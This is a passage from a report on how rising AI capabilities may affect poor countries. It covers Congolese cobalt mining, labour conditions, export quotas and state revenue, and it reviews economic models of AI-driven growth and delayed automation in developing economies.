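Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that this problem is general. A tax system that can detect a minister's hidden income is of little use if the minister's allies decide whom to prosecute. The research group warns of "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of a modern state without its substance, for example by installing an AI audit system whose findings nobody acts on. It recommends that donors pay for such tools only where a government has already shown that it wants to use them. It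 also fears that automation will give rulers less reason to invest in their people.

The phone records that help a ministry find poor people can also show it who meets whom. Rethink Priorities expects AI to make it cheaper for authoritarian governments to watch their critics than to win support with public services. Both uses are possible in Togo, which one family has ruled since 1967.

The Indian and Senegalese failures only partly fit the argument, because neither depended on corrupt or unwilling leaders. Senegal's formula failed mainly because the inspectors had information that the formula lacked, a problem that better data might fix. The Indian tax department wanted the model, but procedural obstacles stalled it.

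Andhra Pradesh offers the best evidence that technology can affect political will as well as depend on it. Local officials who had lost income complained about the fingerprint cards, and the state nearly scrapped them. Workers who were now being paid properly had no comparable way to be heard, but Muralidharan and colleagues had surveyed them and found that they overwhelmingly preferred the cards. The survey helped persuade the government to keep the cards.

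## Cobalt mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo

The Democratic Republic of Congo is too poor to end extreme poverty through its own taxes, but it dominates the supply of cobalt, a metal used in the rechargeable batteries that now power most phones and a growing share of cars. The *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), from the Cobalt Institute, an industry body, puts Congo's share of the cobalt market at 73% in 2025. About three-quarters of Congo's people, or more on some estimates, still live on less than $2.15 a day, even though the country should have grown rich if any poor country could do so by supplying a new technology.

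### How much cobalt AI uses

AI uses very little cobalt. The Cobalt Institute put world demand at 276,000 tonnes in 2025. Electric vehicles used 113,000 tonnes and portable electronics, such as phones and laptops, used 93,000. Most of the rest went into products such as jet-engine alloys, cutting tools and catalysts.

Data centres keep batteries to cover power cuts and sudden swings in demand. The battery maker HiTHIUM, quoted in Data Centre Magazine (2026), estimates that the industry shipped 12 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of lithium-ion batteries to AI data centres in 2025. That is less than 1% of world battery demand, which passed 1,500 GWh according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*.

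Figures for electric cars give an upper limit on the cobalt in data-centre batteries. *Blood Batteries* (Kara, 2025), a University of Nottingham report on Congolese mining, estimates that a typical car battery contains up to 10 kilograms of cobalt. If such a battery stores 60 kilowatt-hours and every data-centre battery had the same chemistry, AI data centres would have used about 2,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, or 0.7% of world demand.

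The true figure is probably far lower, because many of these batteries use lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which contains no cobalt. The market research firm IDTechEx expects data centres to keep buying lithium-ion batteries in the short term, probably the cheaper LFP kind. Operators short of space may choose nickel-manganese-cobalt (NMC) cells, which store more energy in the same volume. HiTHIUM forecasts battery shipments of 272 GWh in 2030, which would require 45,000 tonnes of cobalt if all the batteries contained it. The choice of chemistry will therefore matter more as data centres grow.

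Chips need even less cobalt. Makers of advanced chips lay cobalt films a few nanometres thick around some of the wiring. Ten films, each 10 nanometres thick, on a 30-centimetre silicon wafer would weigh about 60 milligrams, so ten million wafers would carry less than a tonne. People also use AI on phones, which contain about 10 grams of cobalt each, and laptops, which contain about 20 grams, but they were buying these devices long before they used AI.

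Copper links AI to Congo more strongly than cobalt does. Data centres need copper for cables and transformers whatever batteries they use. The notice for the consultancy Benchmark's webinar *Behind the AI Boom* (2026) lists copper, lithium and LFP cells, but not cobalt, among the materials for which AI has become a major source of demand. Congo is one of the largest copper producers, and most of its cobalt comes from the same mines.

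### From the pit to the battery

Industrial companies mine most Congolese cobalt with heavy machinery, usually in joint ventures with Gécamines, the state mining company. The foreign partner typically owns 70% to 90%, and Chinese companies hold majority stakes in 15 of the 19 main copper-cobalt concessions. Kara cites an OECD estimate that the other 20% to 30% of output comes from artisanal mining, which is done by hand or with simple tools, usually outside formal employment.

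Artisanal miners break up the ore with pickaxes and steel bars, in open pits or in tunnels. In Kasulo, a neighbourhood of the city of Kolwezi, the tunnels are up to 60 metres deep and have no supports or ventilation. Women and children wash and sort the ore. Traders called négociants take sacks of ore by motorbike or pickup to depots, where mostly Chinese buyers pay by weight and cobalt content.

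Mining companies then collect the sacks by truck and mix the ore with industrial ore. Kara's researchers followed some sacks from the pit to the processing plant and also saw artisanal miners climb over the walls of industrial mines to dig inside. So a carmaker that buys only from industrial mines cannot be sure that machines dug its cobalt.

Plants in Congo use acid to turn the ore into cobalt hydroxide, the country's main cobalt export. The hydroxide usually travels by truck to the South African port of Durban, which takes more than 20 days, and then by ship to China, which takes another month or more, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). China refined 79% of the world's cobalt in 2024, and two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, made more than half of all electric-vehicle batteries.

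The artisanal miners Kara's team interviewed earned an average of $3.28 for a workday of about nine and a half hours. Men averaged $3.52 and women $1.84. A man who earns $3.52 a day, works six days a week and supports a family of six has about 50 cents a day for each person. Prices are lower in Congo than in the United States, but not by enough to bring that income near the poverty line of $3.00 a day.

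Other people take a share before the ore leaves the area. According to Kara, politically connected or wealthy people set up most of the official cooperatives and charge 10% to 20% of the value of miners' output. In Kasulo, homeowners who advance money for a tunnel under their house usually keep 50% to 60% of the sale price. On each visit to the nearby Mutoshi mine, officials demanded about 8 cents from miners.

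Faber, Krause and Sánchez de la Sierra (2017), in *Artisanal Mining, Livelihoods, and Child Labor in the Cobalt Supply Chain*, tried to measure how much of the ore's price miners lose to later stages of the supply chain. The typical miner reported getting 52 cents for a kilogram of ore containing 6% cobalt, while traders typically reported paying 58 cents. The gap was larger when traders sold to processing plants, with miners receiving between 6% and 46% of the price the plants paid.

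The range is wide because almost no trader would reveal a selling price, and the lowest figures are based on conversations with processing firms. Part of the gap also covers transport costs. But miners probably do have little bargaining power, since at most sites they are organised only in small teams.

Cobalt cost $57,320 a tonne in July 2026 (Reuters, 2026). At that price, the cobalt in a phone costs 57 cents and the cobalt in a car battery costs up to $573. Phone makers could pay twice as much for cobalt and few customers would notice, but the cost in a car is high enough to give carmakers good reason to look for batteries without it.

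### Child labour, forced labour and schooling

Faber and colleagues ran the first random-sample survey of these mining communities. They mapped 180 mining sites, found 426 communities near them, randomly selected 150 and interviewed 2,635 households. They also interviewed 1,575 children separately from their parents. Apple, BMW, Samsung SDI and Sony helped fund the study, but the researchers kept ownership of the data and took no direction from the companies.

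Kara, who wrote the bestseller *Cobalt Red*, instead had 20 field researchers approach people at mines and in mining settlements between 2021 and 2023, and 1,431 completed the survey. The team reached places that a household survey would miss, but his percentages describe only the people who agreed to talk.

| | Faber and colleagues | Kara |
|---|---|---|
| Number of miners | About 36,000 (implied), living in the 426 communities | 273,000 to 314,000 artisanal cobalt miners |
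| Children among miners | 13% are under 18 | 9.2% are under 18, out of school and working at least four hours a day |
| Income | $35 per person a month, at PPP | $3.28 per worker a day, at market rates |

The two counts of miners differ roughly eightfold. Faber and colleagues counted only miners who live in the communities they mapped, though they expected these to be most of the miners. Mining also grew between the two studies. Kara's total relies partly on what cooperatives told the team about mines such as Mutoshi, and cooperatives may not count carefully. Most estimates from before either study were between 100,000 and 150,000, so the true number is very uncertain.

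The percentages for children measure different things, because Kara left out working children who said they attended school. Including them would have almost doubled his figure to about 17% or 18%, well above the figure from Faber and colleagues.

The two studies give different impressions of coercion. Kara classed 36.8% of respondents as forced labourers, counting only miners who reported restricted movement, violence and threats, along with at least three other signs such as withheld wages or excessive hours. Faber and colleagues did not measure forced labour among adults, but they asked working children whose decision it was for them to work in mining. Of the 107 who answered, 64% said they had decided for themselves.

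A child who chooses to mine may still have no good alternative. In Kara's survey, 88% of miners said they started because they had no other way to survive. Among the poorest fifth of households that Faber and colleagues surveyed, 23% had a child working outside the home, compared with 9% of the richest fifth. School fees were the most common reason for keeping a child out of school. These findings support giving families money, as in the Congolese village trial. But money will not stop guards from beating miners, and if Kara is right about forced labour, the mines also need honest policing.

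Malpede (2020), in *The Dark Side of Batteries*, studied how the cobalt boom that began in 2007 affected schooling. He compared people who were aged 6 to 14 at the time and lived within 10 kilometres of a cobalt deposit with people of the same age who lived further away. Those near the deposits completed about half a year less of school. Women there also had more children. Households became better off at first, but the gain was gone after seven years. Malpede found no such effect near cobalt deposits in Zambia, where production did not rise.

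The loss of half a year is hard to reconcile with the household survey. Only about 2.5% of children in the communities Faber and colleagues surveyed worked in mining, and those who had ever done so were about 0.7 years behind others their age. Child mining would therefore account for an average loss of about 0.02 years.

The survey compared children within mining communities, so it would miss harm that the boom did to all of them, for example by drawing teachers to the mines. Some children may also have mined for a few years and stopped, or lived in camps that surveyors didn't reach. Malpede's result suggests the boom damaged schooling, but does not show that child mining caused most of the damage.

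### Export bans and quotas

Congo's government suspended cobalt exports in February 2025, after prices had fallen to a nine-year low. It extended the ban in June (*Congo to replace cobalt export ban with quotas from Oct 16*, 2025), and large producers including Glencore and China's CMOC told customers they could not fulfil their contracts. On 16 October the regulator, ARECOMS, replaced the ban with quotas of 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025 and 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027 (IEA, *DRC ARECOMS Decision No. 004/2025*).

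In June 2026 three ministers signed an order banning exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, according to Reuters' *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026). Concentrate is ore that has had only its first, cheapest stage of processing, and the government wants more of the later stages done in Congo. The order probably changes little for cobalt, because most of it already leaves the country as hydroxide.

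The price of cobalt hydroxide more than quadrupled, then fell by almost half from its April 2026 peak, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). On 23 November the regulator, ARECOMS, announced a second full ban from 30 November, with a review after four months. Mining companies had until 29 November to ship their cargoes. After that the ban applied even to cobalt the regulator had already cleared for export, according to allAfrica's *Le pays suspend ses exportations de cobalt dès le 30 novembre* (2026).

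Congo exported 61,441 tonnes of cobalt in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. When exports fall to 42% of their earlier volume, the price has to rise to about 2.4 times its old level to bring in the same revenue. If cobalt hydroxide sells for four times its price at the bottom of the market, the smaller tonnage earns 1.7 times as much as the larger tonnage would at that bottom price. At a little over twice the bottom price, it earns about 10% less.

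So the quotas seem to have paid off well in the spring of 2026 and roughly broken even by November. This comparison slightly understates their benefit, because the price might have fallen further without them, and Congo still has the cobalt it did not sell.

S&P Global (2025) estimated that export value would rise by 24% in 2027 if cobalt sold for $20 a pound, or about $44,000 a tonne. The Semafor column *DR Congo’s cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* takes this as evidence that the benefit to Congolese people is real. Exporters would gain, but how much of that gain reaches anyone else depends on who holds the quotas.

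An export quota is valuable because it makes cobalt scarce abroad and plentiful in Congo, so whoever holds one can buy or produce cobalt at the low price and sell it at the high one. If a company can produce and deliver a tonne for $27,000 and sell it for $57,000, permission to export that tonne is worth $30,000. A 10% royalty recovers only $5,700 of that for the state.

ARECOMS gave away most of the quotas based on companies' past exports, so the largest went to CMOC, Glencore and Eurasian Resources Group. An auction would have raised more money for the treasury. The regulator also keeps 9,600 tonnes a year to allocate at its discretion to projects it considers strategically important. At $30,000 a tonne, that is $288 million of cobalt a year that officials can give out as favours.

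Administration has been a problem too. ARECOMS required companies to use their quotas for the first half of 2026 by early July or lose them to the state's share. A mining executive told Reuters that 60% to 75% of companies were likely to miss the deadline because of administrative delays. Exports in the first nine months of the year were below the roughly 72,000 tonnes that the quotas allowed.

The bans also cover artisanal cobalt, according to AP's *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). The first ban lasted almost eight months, while Faber and colleagues found that households in mining communities had about two months' income in assets they could sell quickly. Depots that cannot export have less reason to buy ore, so miners may bear much of the cost of a policy whose gains go mainly to companies and the state.

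### Why Congo cannot set the price for long

Carmakers cannot redesign a battery in a month, so a sudden ban pushes up the price of cobalt. Over several years they can switch to LFP batteries, which contain no cobalt. Analysts at S&P Global expected falling sales of plug-in cars in the United States and a shift towards LFP batteries in Europe to hold down demand for cobalt. When Congo announced that it would take back unused quotas, prices hardly moved, and one trader said that supply was "no longer the dominant factor".

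High prices also help other suppliers. Congo's market share fell from 77% in 2024 to 73% in 2025, and MiningMX expects the new ban to benefit Indonesia, the second-largest producer. About 25,000 of the 295,000 tonnes supplied in 2025 came from sources other than mines, presumably mostly from recycling. That total exceeded demand by 19,000 tonnes, even though Congo's exports were stopped for much of the year.

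Much of that surplus is probably still in Congo. The country's market share implies it mined almost 200,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, but its exports in the first half of the year and the quotas for the last quarter add up to only about 62,000. Some metal is lost in processing, but more than 100,000 tonnes probably remained in the country, over a third of a year's world demand. Buyers who expect the government to release this cobalt some day have less reason to pay high prices now.

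Production has since fallen. The Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt Market report H1 2026* (2026) forecasts that world mine output will drop from 267,000 tonnes in 2025 to 225,000 in 2026, mainly because Congolese mines have cut back. But CMOC, the largest producer, kept its output high in the first half of the year, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Cobalt is mined together with copper, so a company that wants the copper will keep producing cobalt even when it cannot sell the cobalt.

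### What cobalt is worth per person

At July's price of $57,320 a tonne, the full 2026 quota of 96,600 tonnes would sell for $5.5 billion. That is $48 a year, or 13 cents a day, for each of Congo's about 115 million people. This is an overestimate, because the price fell after July and cobalt hydroxide sells for less than refined metal.

Much of the $5.5 billion pays for machinery, fuel, wages and transport. Only the resource rent, the money left after costs and a normal profit, could in principle go to the government without driving the mining companies away. The table assumes that costs equal half of sales. The state then collects a 10% royalty on sales, a 30% tax on profit and dividends on the 10% stake that the law gives it in every mine.

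| Cobalt quota for 2026 | Total per year | Per Congolese person per day |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | $5.5 billion | 13 cents |
| Sales less costs | $2.8 billion | 7 cents |
| State's royalty, profit tax and dividends | $1.4 billion | 3 cents |
| State's royalty alone | $0.55 billion | 1 cent |

If a dollar buys twice as much in Congo as in the United States, the 13 cents is equivalent to 26 cents, less than a tenth of the $3.00 poverty line. Selling more cobalt would not raise the figure much. Congo mined about 220,000 tonnes in 2024, and selling that much at the July 2026 price would bring in 30 cents a day per person before costs. Congo could not sell that amount at that price, which was high only because exports were low.

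Sahoo and colleagues estimate that cutting Congo's poverty rate to 1% would cost $31.6 billion a year. Selling the entire cobalt quota would cover about a sixth of that if mining cost nothing.

Congo's copper is worth much more than its cobalt. The US Geological Survey estimates that the country mined about 3.3 million tonnes of copper in 2024, which would be worth roughly $30 billion at $9,000 a tonne. Copper and cobalt sales together would slightly exceed the $31.6 billion, but again the government could collect that much only if it took every dollar and the mines had no costs. Kara cites an estimate that Congo has $24 trillion in untapped minerals, or about $209,000 per person. This figure ignores the cost of extraction, which would take many decades.

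The sum per person is much larger in the mining areas. Lualaba province, which has just over 3 million people, shipped 91% of Congo's cobalt hydroxide in the first half of 2026. If it keeps that share, its part of the quota is worth about $4.60 per resident per day before costs, and the royalty on that part is worth about 46 cents. That would be enough to transform the province, so a shortage of cobalt cannot explain why its miners are poor.

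### What the state collects and where it goes

Congo's mining law used to favour investors. The 2002 code, which the World Bank helped draft, set a royalty of 2% on base metals. A new code in 2018 raised it to 10% for minerals the government declares strategic, including cobalt, and added a 50% tax on windfall profits. Companies have to pay the royalty before a cargo leaves, according to Reuters' *Congo vows to uphold cobalt quotas as exports resume ‘within days’*. This makes the royalty one of the easier taxes for a weak state to collect, since a few large exporters use a handful of border crossings.

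At July's price, the royalty on exports from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $350 million. In April, the president's office expected large tax revenue from cobalt that year, according to Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026). By law, the central government keeps 50% of each royalty, the province gets 25%, the local authority gets 15%, and a fund for future generations gets 10%.

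Collecting mining revenue does not mean that people benefit from it. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, an international scheme to which Congo belongs, compares what mining companies report paying with what government agencies report receiving. This can reveal a payment that disappears between the two. It is much less useful for catching an official who sells a mine for too little, because neither side records the missing money.

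Some of Congo's largest known losses came from selling mining assets for less than they were worth. The Africa Progress Panel, chaired by the former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan, calculated in 2013 that such sales had cost the country at least $1.36 billion between 2010 and 2012. The IMF let a loan programme lapse in 2012 after the government failed to publish the full terms of one such sale.

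In 2023 Congo's state auditor examined Sicomines, a venture in which Chinese companies received mineral rights in exchange for building roads and other public works. It found that the companies had spent about $822 million of the $3 billion promised for these works.

Smaller sums go missing at the mines. The artisanal mining agency underpays its staff, and miners repeatedly told Kara's team that officials extorted "taxes" from them. Faber and colleagues found the secret service providing security at 18% of mines and the presidential guard at 13%, although neither has a mandate to be there. Both answer to the central government, so the researchers suspect that some of the money reaches senior politicians.

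Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of mineral-rich countries to grow slowly and be governed badly. Rulers who get their money from a few mines have less need to tax citizens or to persuade them that the taxes are worth paying. Armed groups fight over mines, and mineral prices swing. In the 1970s and 1980s, high copper prices made Gécamines the largest contributor to Congo's treasury. Mismanagement, theft and falling prices then ruined it, and in the 1990s many people who had depended on the company began mining by hand.

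However, Congo was badly governed before the cobalt boom, and minerals do not always ruin a country. Botswana used diamond revenue to pay for decades of growth. The resource curse is best understood as a risk that weak institutions make much worse.

### Bad terms, bad government or too little cobalt

For Congo as a whole, the biggest problem is that its cobalt is worth too little. Fairer contracts and less corruption could not turn 13 cents a day into an income above the poverty line. Mining revenue can pay for schools, roads and power lines that help other industries grow, but dividing it among citizens would leave most Congolese extremely poor. For countries that sell other materials AI needs, the benefits also depend on how much the material earns per citizen after costs and how easily buyers can replace it.

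Bad government does more to explain poverty in Lualaba, where there is enough cobalt per person to affect living standards. Congo's 2018 mining code should help, since it requires companies to set aside money for local communities and to plan for pollution, but Kara found little enforcement of the environmental rules. Water samples from around Kolwezi contained heavy metals at 10 to 930 times the World Health Organization's limits.

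The government has also licensed fewer than 100 zones for artisanal mining in the two cobalt provinces, far too few for the number of miners. Most therefore work illegally, which makes it easier for officials to extort money from them.

In 2019 the government set up a state company, Entreprise Générale du Cobalt, to buy all artisanal cobalt and pay miners better. Its main buying centre was still not working in spring 2025. By June 2026 the company was exporting, and its shipments grew more that month than any other exporter's. That is progress, but the only legal buyer can also pay miners less, and export figures do not show whether miners are earning more.

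Congo and its miners also sell on poor terms, and miners could be much less poor without any rise in the world price of cobalt. If 300,000 miners work 300 days a year at $3.28 a day, doubling their pay would cost about $300 million a year, or 5% of the value of the 2026 quota. It would help well over a million people, including miners' families. But higher pay would draw more people into dangerous tunnels unless the mines also became safer.

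Processing more of the ore in the country might help less than the government hopes. China's cobalt smelters were under financial pressure in 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market. A Congolese refinery would compete with them while paying more for power and transport. It would create some skilled jobs, but probably not much profit to tax.

Competition between foreign powers could improve Congo's terms. Under a partnership signed in December 2025, the United States promotes investment in Congolese mining and infrastructure, and American investors get the first chance to bid for designated mineral projects. The United States also backs a railway to the Angolan port of Lobito, which would give exporters an alternative to the long road to Durban.

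More bidders should raise the price of mining rights. But if American companies always get the first chance to buy, rivals may not bid, and the price could fall. Publishing every bid and contract would let Congolese auditors and voters check the prices, which they could not do when the government sold mines cheaply between 2010 and 2012.

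## Economic models of AI growth and poor countries

Congo's cobalt and copper tie it to the AI boom, but most poor countries sell little that AI companies need. AI would affect them mainly through the prices of their imports, the jobs their exporters offer and the interest on their debts. Forecasters disagree on whether poor countries would gain. The World Bank calls AI a lifeline for developing countries, while the UN Development Programme, quoted in *What will AI do to global inequality*, expects "a new era of rising inequality between countries". Economists have begun to study the question directly, for example in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026). Estimates range from almost no extra growth to growth faster than any country has ever sustained, mostly because economists disagree about how much work machines will take over.

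### How growth in rich countries would reach poor ones

A clinic in Malawi can benefit from AI without using it. If AI makes medicines and record-keeping software cheaper to develop, the clinic may pay less for both. In *Six takes on AI and global development*, Tadepalli (2026), a development economist who moved into AI safety, expects most of AI's long-run effect to come through such products. Tadepalli gives the example of seeds. Agricultural research concentrates on American crops because research on the crops and growing conditions of poor countries is rarely profitable. If AI cuts the cost of breeding and testing new varieties, that research could become worthwhile.

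Poor countries could also lose their best-tested way of growing, which is exporting simple goods made with cheap labour. South Korea began with textiles in the 1960s and moved on to heavy industry, then electronics. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who earns $150. The difference more than covers shipping, but it stops mattering once robots do the sewing. The commentary cites a prediction that Bangladesh could lose 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years. Service exports look even more exposed, and Kenya is counting on outsourcing for a million new jobs. Tadepalli thinks call centres and similar exports are finished as a route to growth, but that economists overrated them anyway because of India's success.

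The World Bank is less worried about existing jobs. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries, according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). But these estimates cover software, not robots, and they leave out jobs at factories that Ethiopia or Malawi might otherwise have attracted later.

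It is uncertain whether AI would raise or lower the value of raw materials. In 2021 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that AI would let firms produce more with fewer natural resources, which would hurt countries that depend on exporting them. They summarised the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Korinek later suggested, in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that land, raw materials and perhaps energy may instead gain value relative to labour, because firms can build more robots but cannot make more land. Food could then become more expensive, which would help farmers who sell maize and hurt labourers who have to buy it.

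If robot factories in rich countries earn high returns, investors may also move money there and lend less to poor countries. Rafael Latham-Proença, a development grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes the result as a poverty trap in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026). A country that exports less has fewer dollars to buy foreign machines, and costlier loans make those machines harder to finance. Without the machines, it produces too little to invest more the next year.

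Tadepalli fears that higher interest rates could cause a debt crisis even sooner. Governments would have to compete with AI companies for loans, and governments already struggling to repay their debts might default. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study of the US economy from the AI company Anthropic, puts the net return on capital in 2030 at 8.3% in its most extreme scenario, against 6.5% without AI. Government debt in the 26 poorest countries is about 72% of GDP. If the interest rate on all of it rose by the same 1.8 percentage points, they would pay roughly 1.3% of GDP more a year, which is more than low-income countries spend on social protection other than pensions.

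Poor countries' interest costs would rise gradually, because the rates on many loans stay fixed until governments have to replace them, and the poorest countries borrow much of their money from official lenders on easy terms. But the rise would begin when growth speeds up in rich countries, perhaps years before a poor country has any AI growth of its own to help pay for it. High public debt already leaves these governments little to spend on AI, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*.

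### A model of delayed automation

Latham-Proença has tried to calculate how much poor countries would lose by automating late. He presents his model in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) and derives it in a technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026). An economy in the model is a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes, and either people or machines do each one. Output is

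*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*),

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. If machines do 40% of the tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 32%, because the economy has no extra people for the other 60%. If machines do 90% of the tasks, doubling them raises output by 87%. When they do everything, twice the machines make twice the output, including twice as many new machines, and a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

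In the central case, machines in rich countries take over all remaining tasks within 15 years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth rises from 2% a year to 18%. Latham-Proença took the 18% from a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In that scenario, each year a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output, people reinvest 56% of output, and 10% of machines wear out. Reinvestment therefore adds 28% to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 10%, leaving growth of 18%.

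Poor countries follow the same path later, because a firm gives a task to a machine only when the machine is cheaper than a person. Suppose a robot that can replace one worker costs $50,000 a year to own and run. A firm in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000 a year, would save $15,000 by using the robot. A firm in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, where the worker costs $2,000, would lose $48,000. The Lilongwe firm may also face higher interest rates, unreliable power and a lack of engineers, which make the robot even more expensive.

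The firm therefore waits until machines are cheap enough. The wait in years is

*D* = *h* × log₂(*R*),

where *h* is the number of years it takes for the cost of machines to halve, and *R* is how many times higher the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poor country. If *R* is 10 and costs halve every three years, the wait is 3 × 3.32, or about ten years. Three halvings take nine years and make machines eight times cheaper, and about one more year covers the rest.

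Based on wages alone, *R* would be 32.5 in the robot example and the wait would be 15 years. But workers in Lilongwe may complete less work in a year than workers in Seattle, so the gap in labour cost per task may be smaller than the gap in wages. Latham-Proença cannot measure *R* directly, and he settled on a wait of ten years mainly because of how long poor countries took to adopt earlier technologies.

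The Center for Global Development's *New Industrial Revolution* describes two possible futures that correspond to different values of Latham-Proença's *R*. If firms in poor countries need costly equipment and cannot get credit for it, growth will stay in a few rich countries. If anyone can use AI services without such investments, global inequality could fall. *R* would then be close to 1 and the wait close to zero.

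### What a ten-year delay costs

Latham-Proença applies the model to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, whose average income is $4,200 a year. He compares their income if the AI boost arrives at the same time as in rich countries with their income if it arrives ten years later. At its peak, the boost adds 16 percentage points to annual growth, so missing ten years of it divides income by *e*^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95. After 25 years, the late adopters have about a fifth of the income they would have had with immediate adoption.

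A fifth of that income is still far more than these countries have now. The table shows average income after 25 years, calculated with Latham-Proença's equations under his central assumptions and with one assumption changed at a time. Without any AI boost, income would reach about $7,800.

| Assumptions | Immediate adoption | Delayed adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Central case: ten-year delay, full automation, 18% growth | $108,000 | $22,000 |
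| Five-year delay | $108,000 | $48,000 |
| Twenty-year delay | $108,000 | $8,200 |
| Machines take over only half of the remaining tasks | $21,000 | $12,000 |
| Full automation brings 10% growth | $30,000 | $13,000 |

In the central case, a ten-year delay, even the late adopters become five times as rich as they are today and nearly three times as rich as they would be without AI. But if the delay is 20 years, AI adds only about 4% to their income by year 25. The model assumes that these countries would grow by 2.5% a year without AI, but income per person in Sub-Saharan Africa fell by 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2024. If that trend is the baseline instead, a ten-year delay leaves income at about 2.6 times today's level rather than five.

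Latham-Proença estimates that adopting AI one year sooner would be worth as much to these countries as saving 115 million lives. He assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. He considers his central estimate too fragile to rely on, but has more confidence in the reasoning that fast growth abroad makes even a short delay a large loss.

His result depends most on robots. If AI automates only office work, growth in rich countries levels off much earlier, and poor countries could specialise in the physical work that machines cannot do. He accepts that his main point would then matter much less. The 18% is also uncertain. Shortages of land, energy or materials could keep growth well below that rate, while AI that speeds up research could push growth above it.

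The model may be too optimistic in assuming that poor countries eventually automate as fully as rich ones. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many poor countries never finished adopting electricity. If late adopters stopped at half of the remaining tasks, they would grow by 7.7% a year while rich countries grew by 18%, and the ratio of rich countries' incomes to theirs would double about every seven years. Latham-Proença agrees that assuming a fixed delay is probably too optimistic, but kept the assumption for simplicity.

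The model leaves out trade, capital flows and the ownership of machines, so AI cannot make a poor country in the model worse off. AI either adds to the country's ordinary growth or has not yet arrived there.

### Four possible futures

After 25 years, nothing in the model widens or closes the gap between early and late adopters. Latham-Proença describes four scenarios for what could happen next.

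In the plateau scenario, growth stays high everywhere and the fivefold gap remains. In the fade scenario, the AI boost wears off in rich countries while poor countries are still receiving theirs, so the gap closes. Even then, people in poor countries would have spent years with much lower incomes than they could have had.

In the singularity case, growth keeps accelerating and the gap explodes. He does not try to judge this case, because the leading countries might gain permanent control over the rest, or goods might become so abundant that income differences stopped mattering.

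In the convergence scenario, poor countries grow faster than rich ones after the first 25 years. Only this scenario would support the objection that the delay is a brief problem that will solve itself. Latham-Proença thinks it is the best outcome but doubts it will happen by default. Convergence would require growth to come from ideas that poor countries can copy for free, whereas in his model growth comes from machines they have to buy.

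### Why other estimates are so much smaller

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Meets Trade* that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade. Their estimates cover the OECD and G20 economies, which include only India among the eight countries where about half of the world's extreme poor live.

For each industry, they multiply the productivity gain from using AI on a task by the share of the industry's tasks that AI can help with and by the expected rise in the share of firms using AI. They put the gain per task at 30%, based on experiments with software developers, customer service agents and others. If AI can help with a third of an industry's tasks and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 30% × 1/3 × 40%, or 4%, over ten years. The 18% in Latham-Proença's model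 comes from machines building more machines, which this calculation leaves out.

In the OECD study, cheaper imports account for up to half of the gains in OECD members in Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. The study also simulated each country in turn adopting no AI while all the others did. The country still gained from cheaper imports, but its exporters lost sales to more productive rivals, so its income rose only moderately. These losses were largest for countries that export services such as finance. Poor countries that sell coffee or copper compete less directly with AI, so they may lose less.

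Many other estimates fall between these two. The economists Moll and Imas, whom Proenca quotes, consider 4% to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, because firms adopt technology slowly and most work is physical. In the GATE model, described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the world economy grows by 12% a year once machines do 40% of tasks. Latham-Proença's formula gives about 6% at a similar level of automation.

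The OECD's figures are probably too low because they rest on experiments with earlier AI tools, and AI systems can now complete much longer tasks on their own. Latham-Proença cites measurements by the evaluator METR, according to which the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. But full automation within 15 years would also require robots that can build houses and harvest cassava at a reasonable price, and progress in software is weak evidence that such robots will exist by then.

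Korinek and Stiglitz focused less on the size of the boom than on the value of what poor countries sell. If robots replace garment workers in rich countries, the price of shirts falls and Bangladesh earns less, whether or not it adopts AI. Trade could therefore make some countries poorer in absolute terms, which cannot happen in Latham-Proença's model. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that living standards in early industrial countries fell for decades before they rose. The Industrial Revolution also widened the gap between countries. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today.

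### A smaller share of a larger economy

Average income is a weak measure of how poor people are doing if most of it goes to the owners of machines. With Latham-Proença's production function and competitive markets, the owners receive a share *f* of all income and workers receive 1 − *f*. When machines do everything, *f* is 1 and the workers' share falls to zero. A Malawian farmer with no land or company shares would then gain nothing from an average income of $22,000 unless someone gave them part of it.

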